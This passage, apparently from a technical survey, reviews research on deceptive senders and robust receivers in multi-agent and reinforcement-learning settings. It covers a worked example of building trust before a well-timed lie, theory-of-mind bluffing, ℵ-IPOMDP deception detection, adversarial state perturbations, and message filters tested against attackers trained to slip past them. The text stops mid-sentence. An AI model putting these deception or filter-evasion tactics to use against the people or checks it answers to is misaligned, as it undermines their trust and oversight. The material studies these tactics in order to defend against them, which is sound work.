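*Dynamic Information Manipulation Game* (Liu and Zhu, 2023) puts a manipulator between a controller and its sensors. The controller follows the policy that would be best if its observations were genuine, so the manipulator can compute that policy and predict every action. The manipulator can change what the controller observes, but the hidden part of the state must still follow its true probabilities at each step. Liu and Zhu point out that the controller can act on a single observation per step but can't tell from it whether that observation is genuine.

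### Telling the truth for three days

Suppose the two vehicles from the route example meet on four days. Each day, route A is equally likely to be clear or blocked, and only the sender sees which. The receiver assumes that the sender's sensor is either reliable, and right 90% of the time, or useless, and reports at random. The receiver's trust, c, is the probability it assigns to the sensor being reliable, and starts at 0.2. Every evening, a road bulletin reveals whether that day's report was right.

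Let c be the probability the receiver gives to the sensor being reliable. After hearing "blocked", the receiver puts the chance that A is clear at 0.5 − 0.4c, so it switches to B once c is above 0.25. A correct report multiplies the odds that the sensor is reliable, c/(1 − c), by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a wrong one by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

The sender wants a clear route A to itself. This is worth 1 to it on each of the first three days and 6 on the fourth, when both vehicles carry six times the usual load. The table follows the pair when A happens to be clear every day:

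| Day | State of A and trust | Chance that A is clear after "blocked" | Receiver's reply to "blocked" | Sender's expected total if it tells the truth today | Sender's expected total if it lies today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear, 0.20 | 0.42 | A | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | clear, 0.31 | 0.38 | B | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | clear, 0.45 | 0.32 | B | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | clear, 0.59 | 0.26 | B | 0 | 6 |

The receiver would believe a lie on day 2 or 3, but the sender does better to tell the truth on those days. A lie would lower trust to 0.08 on day 2 or 0.14 on day 3, leaving too little time to rebuild it before day 4. Waiting until day 4 to lie gains the sender 3 on average, because A is clear on half of all fourth days. Lying as soon as the receiver would believe it gains an average of only 1.5. After a longer run of truthful reports, the sender could lie once and still be believed afterwards, because four correct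 reports raise trust to 0.72 and one lie then lowers it only to 0.34.

The true reports help the receiver, however. It averages 5 on the first day, when it ignores "blocked", and 7 on each of the next two. On the fourth day it always takes B and earns 24, for a total of 43, compared with 45 if it had ignored the sender throughout. Had the fourth day's load been normal, its total would have been 23 with the sender and 20 without. A sender that wants the receiver to lose therefore benefits from building trust only if a later lie can do more harm than the true reports did good.

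The receiver's mistake was to consider only good and bad sensors, and never a sender with a good sensor and a plan.

### Levels of reasoning

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent believes and wants, and researchers grade it by depth. A level −1 agent does not model others and treats them as part of the environment. A level-0 agent infers another agent's aims from its actions, but assumes that agent does not consider who is watching. A level-1 agent models the other as level-0, so it can predict what its own actions will lead that agent to conclude. A level-2 agent models the other as level-1, and so on. The usual mathematical framework is the interactive POMDP (IPOMDP), in which the hidden state includes the other agent's aims and beliefs.

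An agent in this hierarchy cannot model an agent that reasons more deeply than it does, because the model would have to contain the first agent's own reasoning, and therefore the model itself. A level-0 receiver therefore cannot represent the idea "this agent is acting so that I will believe something false".

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, build this gap into their definition of deception. The deceiver must gain at least as much as it could from any other policy. It must make the victim rate a false account of the deceiver at least as likely as the true one, and this belief must lead the victim to a worse action. The deceiver must also reason more deeply than the victim. Under this last condition, two equally deep reasoners cannot deceive each other, although one could still mislead the other by tampering with its sensors.

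### A bluff in the row–column game

An earlier version of the same work, *Detecting and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), shows the levels at work in a zero-sum game. One player picks a row and the other picks a column, at the same time. The numbers are what the row player wins and the column player loses:

| | Column L | Column M | Column R |
|---|---|---|---|
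| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Chance selects Game 1 or Game 2 with equal probability, and the players stay in that game for 12 rounds. In the cases described here, only the row player knows which game it is. Neither player sees any payoffs until the end, so the column player can learn about the game only from the row player's choices, which therefore work as reports.

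A level −1 row player assumes that the column player chooses at random. In Game 1, the top row then averages 2 and the bottom row 2/3, so the row player plays top. In Game 2, it plays bottom because that row has the higher average. A level-0 column player expects the row player to choose this way, so when it sees "top" it infers Game 1, picks M and loses nothing.

A level-1 row player exploits this inference by opening with the bottom row in Game 1. The column player infers that they are playing Game 2 and picks L, which would lose it nothing in Game 2 but loses it 4 points in Game 1. In the simulations, the row player finished 7 points ahead on average, and the largest possible gap in a round is 8.

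A level-2 column player expects the bluff. It sees "bottom", infers Game 1 and picks R, winning 2 per round. The level-1 row player cannot model an opponent that expects the bluff, so it attributes the unexpected column to the small amount of randomness in every player's choices and continues to lose.

The bluff gains much less against an opponent that knows how the row player behaves. This opponent holds an honest row player to 0 and takes 2 points per round from one that always bluffs. The row player does better if it bluffs with probability 1/4 and then keeps to the row it opened with. On seeing "top", the column player then believes it is in Game 1 with probability 3/4. If it plays M, it loses nothing in Game 1 and 4 points in Game 2, an average of 1. It also loses an average of 1 with R, and 3 with L. The row player can therefore secure 1 point per round even if its opponent knows the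 plan. The other 3 points it takes from a level-0 opponent are due to that opponent's shallow model.

### Noticing that no known opponent fits

The column player could protect itself by reasoning more deeply, but its opponent could reason more deeply too. Alon and colleagues propose a defence that works without increasing the receiver's depth of reasoning. The receiver only has to notice that its opponent is behaving unlike any opponent it can model, even if it doesn't understand the deception. They call the method the ℵ-IPOMDP, after the Hebrew letter aleph, their label for opponents outside the receiver's model.

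The receiver simulates many possible histories for each type of opponent it knows, 200 of them in the 2026 version, and applies two tests:

1. The first test looks at the pattern of the opponent's actions. The receiver compresses the real sequence and the simulated ones with gzip, a common file-compression program that shrinks repetitive data more. If the real sequence compresses much better or much worse than a type's simulated sequences, that type fails. For types whose actions do not depend on the past, the receiver can simply compare how often each action occurs.
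2. The second test compares the receiver's total reward so far with the totals in the simulations. A deceiver has to leave its victim with less than the victim expects, or it gains nothing from the deception.

The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either test in any round. Once no type is left, it stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a protective policy. In a zero-sum game, this is the policy with the best worst-case outcome. In a mixed-motive game, it is a "grim trigger", which refuses all cooperation from then on. Unlike a check on a single message, the method can catch a sequence in which every individual action looks normal.

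In the row–column game, Alon and colleagues gave this defence to the level-1 row player facing the level-2 column player. The row player could use only the first test because the payoffs were hidden. A level-0 opponent would have answered the bluff with L, so when the column player repeatedly chose R, the row player could rule out a level-0 opponent. The row player then switched to the row with the better worst case, which is also the honest choice. In Game 1, this is the top row, which never loses, while the bottom row can lose 2. The column player's best reply was the column that pays 0, and the row player's losses stopped. The defence therefore protected a bluffer from a deeper reasoner, but the experiment did not test how well it would protect the bluff's intended target, the level-0 column player.

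### The ultimatum game

Their main experiment did protect a level-0 receiver. In each of 12 rounds, the sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share in steps of 0.1. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The receiver knows three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two bargain, starting near zero and raising their offers after rejections, but one always keeps at least 0.1 and the other at least 0.5.

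The receiver rejects low offers from a bargainer to get higher ones. It accepts anything from a random sender, because rejections do not change what such a sender offers next. A level-1 sender therefore pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a bargainer would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply. The low offers do not expose the pretence, because a random sender is as likely to produce one sequence as any other. The receiver considered "random" the most likely type in all 12 rounds. On average, a sender with a minimum share of 0.1 kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and one with a minimum share of 0.5 kept 70% more.

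Alon and colleagues assume that the sender knows how the defence's two tests work and can predict when they will fire. The sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers to pass the compression test and raise some of them to pass the reward test. With the defence in place, the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40% in one of the reported settings.

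The deceiver can always take as much as the reward test allows, so a stricter test limits it more. In a rough calculation, a truly random sender offers 6 units over 12 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the test accepts the middle 80% of totals, a deceiver can pass in the final round by offering a total of about 4.6 units, 1.4 less than average. If the test accepts only the middle 40%, the deceiver has to offer about 5.4. Without the test, it could offer 0.1 each round and give away only 1.2.

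### The price of false alarms

A strict test also rejects many honest senders. In the examples that Alon and colleagues plot, the reward test accepts totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles, so more than half of truly random senders fail in any given round, and one failure triggers permanent refusal. The threat has no effect on a random sender, so refusing only loses the receiver an average of 0.5 per round.

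Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of strictness for the two tests, and none was best against every sender. Against the deceptive senders, the receiver's average reward ranged from almost nothing to almost 0.5 per round. Some combinations cut its reward by more than half compared with no defence. The sender that insisted on keeping 0.5 took part only when the tests were lenient. Alon and colleagues count its withdrawal as successful deterrence, but the receiver also earns nothing when it gets no acceptable offer. A smaller gap between the two players' rewards therefore does not prove that the receiver is better off.

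The tests are hard to tune because the receiver has no model of the deceiver. It can estimate how often the tests will reject known types, but not how often they will miss an unknown one. A mismatch can also come from a wrong assumption about an honest opponent, and the basic reward test is triggered even when an opponent is more generous than expected. Deeper reasoning carries a similar risk. Alon reports in *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* that too much theory of mind leads to "paranoid-like" over-interpretation of others.

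### Exploiting limited attention

Both tests need data that could contradict the receiver's beliefs, and a receiver with limited attention may never collect it. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (Karabag, Milzman and Topcu, 2025) studies such a receiver, a defender who moves along one edge of an 11 × 11 grid while an attacker crosses the grid and tries to reach that edge as far from the defender as possible. At each step, the defender can measure either the attacker's sideways position or its distance from the edge, but not both. The defender picks the measurement that best resolves uncertainty about the states where its choice of action matters most.

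The defender assumes that the attacker follows its equilibrium policy, which avoids early sideways moves because a fully informed defender would have time to copy them. It therefore seldom checks the sideways position early on. An attacker that knows this can drift sideways unnoticed:

| What the defender sees | Attacker's policy | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Equilibrium | −0.894 |
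| One measurement per step | Equilibrium | −0.958 |
| One measurement per step | Exploits the defender's beliefs | −2.876 |

The score is minus the final distance between the two players, slightly discounted for time. Limited attention hurt the defender very little as long as its assumption about the attacker was right. When the assumption was wrong, the final distance grew from about one cell to about three.

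At the eighth step, the defender often measured the sideways position correctly but hardly changed its belief, because it treated the surprising reading as sensor noise. The attacker planned only one step ahead, so a longer plan might do more damage, but Karabag and colleagues let it see every observation the defender received, which a real attacker rarely could. In 100 randomly generated games, exploiting the defender's beliefs lowered the defender's return whichever method it used to choose its sensors.

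### Exploiting predictable exploration

A learner can be vulnerable even if it has no explicit beliefs about its opponent. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) studies two players who learn by trial and error. In each round, a player makes a small random change to its action, observes its cost, and uses the result to estimate which direction would lower the cost. The estimate is sound only if the other player's random changes are unrelated to its own.

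Suppose player 2 receives a leaked signal about player 1's random change before acting, and adds c times that signal to its own action. Player 1's estimate of how its cost changes with its own action then becomes, apart from a small error that also exists without deception,

∇₁J₁ + cΓᵀ∇₂J₁

J₁ is player 1's cost. ∇₁J₁ is the true effect of player 1's action on that cost, and ∇₂J₁ is the effect of player 2's action. Γ measures how closely the signal follows player 1's random change. The second term is an effect of player 2's behaviour that player 1 mistakes for an effect of its own. Player 2 never tampers with the cost measurements, and each of its actions is a legitimate move.

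Tang and colleagues simulate two players who share two congested resources. When player 1 tries using more of a resource, player 2 tends to use more of it too, so player 1 overestimates the cost of extra use and settles for less. With a noisy signal that leaked 75% of the time, player 1's total use fell from about 2.67 to 1.92, while player 2's rose from 3.67 to 4.02. Player 2's long-run cost fell by about 1.15. Putting the new allocations into the paper's cost formula shows that player 1's cost rose by about 0.77.

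Any steady correlation with the random changes is therefore enough for this attack, so it needs much less information than the attack on the defender's attention. It is also easier to stop. In the simulations, learning returned to the normal outcome when the signal reached player 2 one round late, or when, after the leak, player 1 privately flipped the sign of its random change half the time or drew a new one.

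## Choosing actions that hold up under every state a report allows

A receiver can protect itself without working out whether the sender is lying, as long as it knows how far a report can be from the truth. It treats the report as a clue, lists every true state in which the sender could have made it, and looks for an action that does tolerably well in all of them. Let L(r) be the list for report r, meaning every state s for which B(s) contains r. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the receiver can expect if it takes action a in state s. The rule is

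choose the action a with the highest value of [ min over s in L(r) of Q(s, a) ]

The rule appeared in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) applies it to a robot that must avoid another moving agent whose observed position may be wrong.

Suppose a robot wants to cross a lane, and a vehicle in the lane reports that it is three cells from the crossing. The report can be wrong by up to one cell, so the true distance is 2, 3 or 4 cells.

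| Action | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at normal speed | −12 | 10 | 10 | 2.7 | −12 |
| Cross fast | 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Wait | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A robot that trusts the report crosses at normal speed. One that averages over the three distances crosses fast, and one that follows the rule waits.

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) argues against averaging over the candidate states because it mixes a bad candidate with harmless ones, and the attacker is free to pick the bad one. This overstates the sender's power, since the sender chooses the report but not the state. In the two-route example with a sender that may say anything, every report allows both states. The worst case of A is 0, so the rule picks B and earns 4, although a receiver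 that ignored the sender and took A would average 5. The rule is therefore a cautious shortcut and does not solve the min-max problem. Kaplowitz and colleagues solve that problem to a chosen accuracy for a given distribution of starting states.

### How memory shortens the list

An earlier report may rule out some of the candidates. Suppose the vehicle always moves one cell closer per step, and one step ago it reported a distance of 5. It was 4, 5 or 6 cells away then, so it must be 3, 4 or 5 cells away now. The new report allows 2, 3 or 4, and only 3 and 4 fit both reports. Crossing at normal speed is worth 10 in either case, so the robot crosses.

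Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, write this update as

new list = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s on the old list } ∩ L(new report)

If the receiver knows which moves are possible and how large an error can be, the update never rules out the true state. Unlike Bayes' rule, it also doesn't require an estimate of how often the sender lies.

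The list of candidates gets shorter only if the errors vary. A vehicle that adds one cell to every report leaves three candidates at each step, as does an honest vehicle, whose error is always zero. A vehicle that adds a cell in one report and subtracts a cell in the next reveals its exact position. Remembering past reports can therefore help a receiver more when the sender lies carelessly than when it is honest.

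### Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning

Everett and colleagues apply the rule to a network that has already learned its values from true states. Those values assume that later observations will be accurate, so they leave out the harm that later false reports could do. Sun and Zheng's 2024 method uses the worst case during learning too. It extends Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a) by trial and error. After each step, ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate towards a target, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The pessimistic version for neural networks works like this:

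1. In true state s, a simulated sender looks for the allowed report that leads the receiver to the action with the lowest Q(s, a).
2. The receiver updates its list and takes the action with the best worst case, or occasionally a random action in order to explore.
3. The receiver learns its reward R and the next true state, which it can see only in training.
4. It moves Q(s, a) towards R + γ × (the best worst-case value over its list of candidates).

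This process may never settle, because the simulated sender's reports and the receiver's actions both change as the values change. Sun and Zheng still give a bound on how far the result can fall below the best reward available without an attack. At γ = 0.99, however, the bound is 19,900 times a term that grows with the size of the report error, so it is useful only for tiny errors.

They tested the method in a 10 × 10 maze. The receiver earns 200 for reaching gold, loses 50 for reaching a bomb and loses 1 per step, and the reports give its own coordinates. The table shows average rewards over ten episodes, with errors of up to 0.5 in each coordinate for the attacks:

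| Receiver | No attack | Reports chosen to lower the action's value | Reports chosen to hide the best action | Trained sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 157 | −53 | 98 | −36 |
| Penalised for changing its action when reports change slightly | 21 | −100 | −100 | −68 |
| Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning | 163 | 176 | 114 | 177 |

The advantage is large in two of the three attacks. In the third, the gap between 98 and 114 is small compared with the variation between episodes.

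Sun and Zheng also tested parts of the method separately. Under the first attack, the worst-case rule without memory scored −71, and an ordinary network acting on a single state estimated from memory scored 46. They did not test an ordinary network with the worst-case rule over the whole list, so it is unclear whether pessimistic learning contributed anything.

### Separating cautious action from cautious learning

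Searching the list slows down every decision. If pessimistic learning made the values themselves robust, a trained receiver could skip the search and trust each report. To test whether it does, Venkatesh and colleagues built a variant called PB-GT, for "pessimistic behavior, greedy target". It gathers experience in the same cautious way but learns with the ordinary Q-learning target, and after training it trusts reports. With a discount factor below 1 and enough exploration, that target leads to the correct values for a world with true reports, which removes the convergence problem.

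They then tested each set of learned values with both ways of choosing actions. The first test used a 5 × 5 grid with gold worth 10, a bomb worth −10 and a loss of 1 per move, and a report could be wrong by one cell. The averages cover 500 training runs:

| Learned values | Choice of action | Honest reports | Senders trained against this combination | Worst of 22 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
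| Ordinary | Trust the report | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Best worst case | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Pessimistic | Trust the report | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| PB-GT | Trust the report | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Best worst case | −732 | −611 | −848 |

(The 22 conditions are 21 trained senders and honest reporting. In the fourth column, the senders facing the worst-case rule could also see the receiver's list.)

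Most of the protection came from how the receiver chose its action. Using the worst-case rule instead of trusting the report improved the result in the last column in 89.6% of runs with pessimistic values and 76.4% with PB-GT values. When both receivers used the worst-case rule, the one with pessimistic values did better in 65.4% of runs. PB-GT as designed did about as badly under attack as ordinary Q-learning, so gathering experience under false reports gave little protection by itself.

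But the defence was hardly worth having on this grid. With honest reports it averaged −687, worse than the −612 that an undefended receiver averaged against senders trained to fool it. In 268 of the 500 runs, honest reporting alone gave the full method its lowest score. The list averaged 3.64 cells when reports were honest and 2.53 under attack. Venkatesh and colleagues explain that, with honest reports, a bomb was often close enough to make the receiver overcautious. About 70% of the episodes with honest reports ran to the limit of 1,000 steps.

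Trained senders also did far more damage when they could see the list, lowering the full method's average from −159 to −435.

The defence worked much better on a continuous version of the grid, where each move covers 0.5 and each coordinate can be wrong by 0.25:

| Receiver | Honest reports | Sender that tries 32 reports per step | Trained sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trusts reports | 4.1 | −20.8 | −18.1 |
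| PB-GT, trusts reports | 4.6 | −16.1 | −14.1 |
| Pessimistic, list from memory | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Pessimistic, list from latest report only | −0.6 | −26.0 | −28.2 |

Without memory, the pessimistic receiver did worse than one with no defence. In a further comparison over five runs, PB-GT values with the worst-case rule averaged 4.4, 1.9 and 2.3 in these three conditions, while pessimistic values averaged 2.9, 0.8 and −0.1, so pessimistic learning brought no measurable benefit here. The trained senders could not see the list, so these scores may overstate how well the defence works.

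The third test was CartPole, in which the receiver balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. Random errors in the readings reduced an ordinary receiver's average from 500 to 291, while the pessimistic method averaged 484 and PB-GT averaged 131. An ordinary network with no further training scored the full 500 when it used the worst-case rule. A stronger attack applied the most damaging constant error to the pole readings. Under this attack, the same network averaged 429 with the worst-case rule and 179 when it treated the readings as correct.

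### Practice against a trained sender

Another approach is to train the receiver against the worst sender that training can find. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a sender and a receiver in turns, each against the other's current policy. The receiver's network carries information forward from earlier steps, so it can learn to use history without keeping an explicit list, and it makes each decision without a search.

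In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they attacked each receiver in many ways and recorded its lowest average reward:

| Receiver | No attack | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,117 | −660 |
| With memory | 5,609 | −886 |
| With memory, trained against a sender | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| The same, with a penalty on changes of action | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Memory helped the receiver only after it had trained against a hostile sender. The CartPole network did not need this training, because the worst-case rule specified how to use its list.

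A receiver trained against an attacker may adapt to that particular attacker, as *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) notes. The list of states a report allows covers any sender that stays within the error bound, including one the receiver did not meet in training. Venkatesh and colleagues did not run alternating training on their tasks, so their results do not show which approach protects better.

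### What the caution costs

The loss under honest reports also occurs beyond small grids. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, found that without an attack, Everett and colleagues' method scored 13 in the video game Pong, while an ordinary receiver scored 21.

Belaire and colleagues propose a compromise that weights each candidate state, giving little weight to a state in which an attacker could have sent a more damaging report than the one that arrived. Their receiver scored the full 21 in Pong without an attack and at least 20.8 under two standard attacks. But the weights depend on a guess about how the attacker chooses reports, and an attacker trained against the finished policy did more damage. In Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, that attacker cut the reward from 3,766 to 2,580, while it stayed at or above 3,370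 under the two standard attacks.

A wrong error bound is more dangerous than excess caution, and memory can increase the danger. Suppose the vehicle in the lane can misreport its position by two cells, but the robot assumes an error of at most one. The vehicle is at 3 and reports 5, then moves to 2 and reports 3. Because the robot remembers the first report, its list of possible positions contains only 3 and 4, so it crosses at normal speed and gets −12. Without memory, it would have had 2 on its list and waited. Sometimes a wrong bound leaves the list empty, which proves that an assumption has failed. Venkatesh and colleagues' receiver then trusts the report, which is a poor choice if the sender is hostile. However, the list never became empty in the runs they logged.

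For ordinary sensor noise, Everett and colleagues suggest a bound of two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of errors, but a hostile sender's errors don't follow that distribution. A correct bound may also be too wide to be useful. In a two-run test on CartPole, doubling the possible error in the pole readings from 0.05 to 0.10 cut the receiver's average score under the worst constant error from 500 to 140.

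Learning the values also requires true states. When Sun and Zheng trained their maze receiver mostly on falsified reports, its average fell from 163 to 102 without an attack, and from 177 to 13 against the trained sender with errors of up to 0.5.

The list search also made each decision 2.3 times slower on the continuous grid, 6.8 times slower on the small grid and 34 times slower in CartPole. CartPole decisions still took about a millisecond, but the search checked just two values for each of four quantities, or 16 points. With 20 quantities, the same coarse search would have to check over a million points. Everett and colleagues avoid the search by calculating a guaranteed lower bound on each action's value from the range of possible inputs. The bound is quick to compute but can be lower than the true worst case, which may change the receiver's choice.

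### False reports outside the bound

An error bound works best for quantities such as position or speed, where a small error means a nearby state. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that false observations can change the meaning of a scene and still fit the receiver's history. Such observations can defeat existing defences because they fall outside a numerical bound.

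A plain lie can have the same effect. If a sender might say "blocked" regardless of what it has seen, the report doesn't rule out any states. A receiver that dismisses the possibility of a lie because the lie would be too large may remove the true state from its list of possible states.

If a receiver reads an accurate but outdated report, such as "blocked an hour ago", as a description of the present, it removes "clear" from its list of possible states. If the sender is silent, the receiver has no report to compare with the list, so it is left with only the states that could have followed from the earlier ones.

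Learned messages pose a more basic problem, because the receiver must know which states could have produced a message before it can list them. A limit on how much a sender can change the numbers in a message is not enough to identify those states, since a small change may correspond to a very different state.

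## Detecting, repairing and discounting false messages

A receiver that cannot list the states behind a learned message can still check the message for signs that it is false. A false message may differ from the sender's usual messages, disagree with what nearby agents send, or not fit what the sender does next. Since 2020, researchers have built defences based on each of these signs. Some replace suspect messages, and others reduce their influence on the receiver's action.

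### Marking suspect messages and rebuilding them

Xue and colleagues followed their 2022 attack with a filter, made of two neural networks, that sits between the senders and the receivers. The detector reads each message separately and outputs the probability that someone has altered it, and the filter randomly marks the message with that probability. The reconstructor replaces each marked message with an estimate of the original. Unmarked messages go through unchanged.

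The filter learns in simulation, where the experimenters know which messages the attacker altered and what the originals were. The detector learns from the team's reward under attack and also from labels that identify the altered messages, since reward alone tends to leave it stuck with a poor solution. The reconstructor learns to reproduce the original message as closely as possible. It also trains on unaltered messages, which it should return unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm.

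The attacker's policy stays fixed while the filter learns. For example, if a compromised agent always added 0.3 to the first number in its message, the reconstructor could learn to subtract 0.3, much as the receiver in the two-route case can reverse a predictable liar's reports.

Xue and colleagues tested the filter on three communication methods:

- CommNet, in which each agent receives the average of all messages, played predator–prey. The filter brought its return back close to the original level, both when failed catches carried no penalty and when they did.
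- TarMAC, in which receivers learn how much attention to pay to each message, controlled the cars in the traffic tasks. In the easy task, its success rate had fallen from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. In the hard task, the filter raised it from 88.8% to 93.2%, but the margin of error was about 8 points.
- NDQ, which learns to communicate as little as possible, played StarCraft II. With the filter, its win rate recovered to about 60% in one scenario and 55% in another.

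Both networks were necessary. The team did poorly when random messages replaced the reconstructor's output, and when the filter rebuilt a randomly chosen agent's message instead of using the detector to choose one.

In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue that repairing messages is not very practical, because a useful message contains something the receiver does not know, and an attacker who replaces the whole message leaves the receiver nothing to rebuild it from. Xue and colleagues' attack was easier to undo because it added changes to the original message.

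### A game between attackers and filters

A filter trained against one attacker may fail against another. To test this, Xue and colleagues froze the filter and retrained the attacker against it. CommNet's return fell by about 30% in the version without a penalty and 20% in the version with one. The StarCraft team's win rate also dropped significantly.

Their answer, called ℜ-MACRL, treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game in which the filter's payoff is the team's return. Neither side has to settle on a single policy. Each keeps a growing collection and draws from it at random:

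1. Start with a few attackers and a few filters.
2. Play every attacker against every filter and enter the team's average return in a table.
3. Solve the table as a zero-sum game. The solution gives the probability with which each side should use each of its policies.
4. Train a new attacker against the current mixture of filters, and a new filter against the current mixture of attackers.
5. Add both to the collections, fill in the missing entries of the table and solve it again.
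6. Stop when training no longer produces a policy that the collections lack, or after a set number of rounds.

Suppose the table after the first round looks like this:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 40 | 28 |
| Filter 2 | 30 | 38 |

Filter 1 alone guarantees the team 28, and filter 2 alone guarantees 30. A team that uses filter 1 with probability 0.4 and filter 2 with probability 0.6 averages 34 against either attacker. The next attacker must therefore find a weakness in the mixture. If it holds the team to 31, for example, it is added to the table, and the next filter must counter it too.

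The measured gains were small:

| Task | Return with one filter | Return with a mixture of filters | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey, no penalty | 40.74 | 41.75 | 2% |
| Predator–prey, with penalty | 31.91 | 35.38 | 11% |
| Traffic, easy | −4.24 | −4.08 | 4% |
| Traffic, hard | −9.80 | −9.33 | 5% |
| StarCraft II, first scenario | 11.32 | 12.36 | 9% |
| StarCraft II, second scenario | 16.33 | 17.70 | 8% |

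These averages probably do not measure the worst case. Xue and colleagues stopped the original attack on predator–prey when the return reached 23 and 20, which they describe as falls of 40% and 33%, so the undisturbed team must have earned about 38 and 30. Both kinds of filter score above those returns in the table, so the attackers in this comparison can have done little damage on average. Xue and colleagues also do not report what happens when a new attacker trains against the finished mixture, which is the test the single filter failed.

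### Comparing the messages of nearby agents

Xue and colleagues' detector checks each message separately, but a false message can look ordinary on its own. The earlier *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) compares messages with each other. Agents that are close together see overlapping parts of the world, so their messages should be related. The filter uses a Gaussian process to learn how closely related they should be, given the agents' relative positions. A Gaussian process is a statistical model in which the correlation between values at two places depends on where those places are.

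The receiver's inputs are the messages that arrive at one moment and the relative positions of their senders. It considers three explanations for each message:

- The sender is telling the truth, so its message is related to its neighbours' messages in the way their positions predict.
- The sender is telling a plausible lie. The message describes a scene that could occur, but has no connection with what the neighbours see.
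- The sender is telling an implausible lie, which could be anything.

The receiver tries out combinations of explanations for the whole group, calculates how well each combination fits the messages, and uses Bayes' rule to compute its probability. To get its confidence in a sender, between 0 and 1, the receiver adds up the probabilities of all combinations in which that sender is truthful. It then multiplies the sender's message by this confidence before adding it to the others.

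For example, suppose each message is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and honest neighbours' numbers have a correlation of 0.9. The receiver's own number is 1. The receiver starts 90% confident in its neighbour, and only the first two explanations are possible.

| Neighbour's number | Likelihood if true | Likelihood if a plausible lie | Receiver's confidence |
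|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 71% |
| −1 | 0.00007 | 0.24 | 0.3% |

The numbers 1 and −1 are equally common, so a check on each message alone would treat them the same. The comparison almost certainly exposes −1, but a liar that has seen 1 can send 0 and keep most of its influence.

Mitchell and colleagues measured how much such knowledge is worth to an attacker. Six agents each saw a small patch of a photograph and had to decide together whether it showed an aeroplane or a car, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One agent could be faulty or hostile:

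| Sixth agent | No filter | Filter that checks each message alone | Filter that compares messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75.0% | 74.5% | 76.2% |
| Faulty | 74.2% | 72.7% | 74.6% |
| Trained without knowing about any filter | 50.2% | 73.3% | 75.2% |
| Trained against the filter in use | 50.2% | 54.0% | 63.5% |

(Without a filter, the last two attackers are the same.)

Both filters stopped an attacker that had not trained against them. Once the attacker trained against the filter it faced, the filter that checks each message alone was nearly useless, but the one that compares messages preserved about half of the team's advantage over guessing.

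The results were similar in the coverage task, where one robot is self-interested. The table shows how much of the map all six robots had covered after 58 steps, the time an ideal team would need to cover all of it:

| Team | Area covered |
|---|---|
| All honest, no filter | 71.9% |
| All honest, with filter | 70.4% |
| All honest, no messages | 45.9% |
| One liar, no filter | 44.5% |
| One liar that does not know about the filter, with filter | 64.9% |
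| One liar trained against the filter, with filter | 56.5% |

The last liar still covered more than twice as much ground as each of its teammates. But it had to keep its messages close to honest ones to get them accepted, so it did less damage than a liar facing no filter. Mitchell and colleagues therefore argue for judging a filter by the harm done by the strongest attack that gets through it. A filter's detection rate against known attacks is little indication of that harm.

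The method also needs a correct upper limit on the number of liars. In a version of the photograph task with eight agents, accuracy stayed between 71% and 77% when the receivers allowed for at least as many liars as there were, but fell to between 52% and 58% when they allowed for too few.

### Checking a report against the sender's actions

Mitchell and colleagues' filter does not use senders' actions. In the two-route example, a vehicle that reports route A "blocked" and then drives down it reveals that its report was false. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) uses such mismatches in a defence that needs no extra training. The receiver works out what it would do if it had seen what the sender reports, and compares that with what the sender does.

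Let o be the reported observation, a the action the sender then takes, and Q(o, a) the value of that action according to the receiver's own network. The action is consistent with the report if

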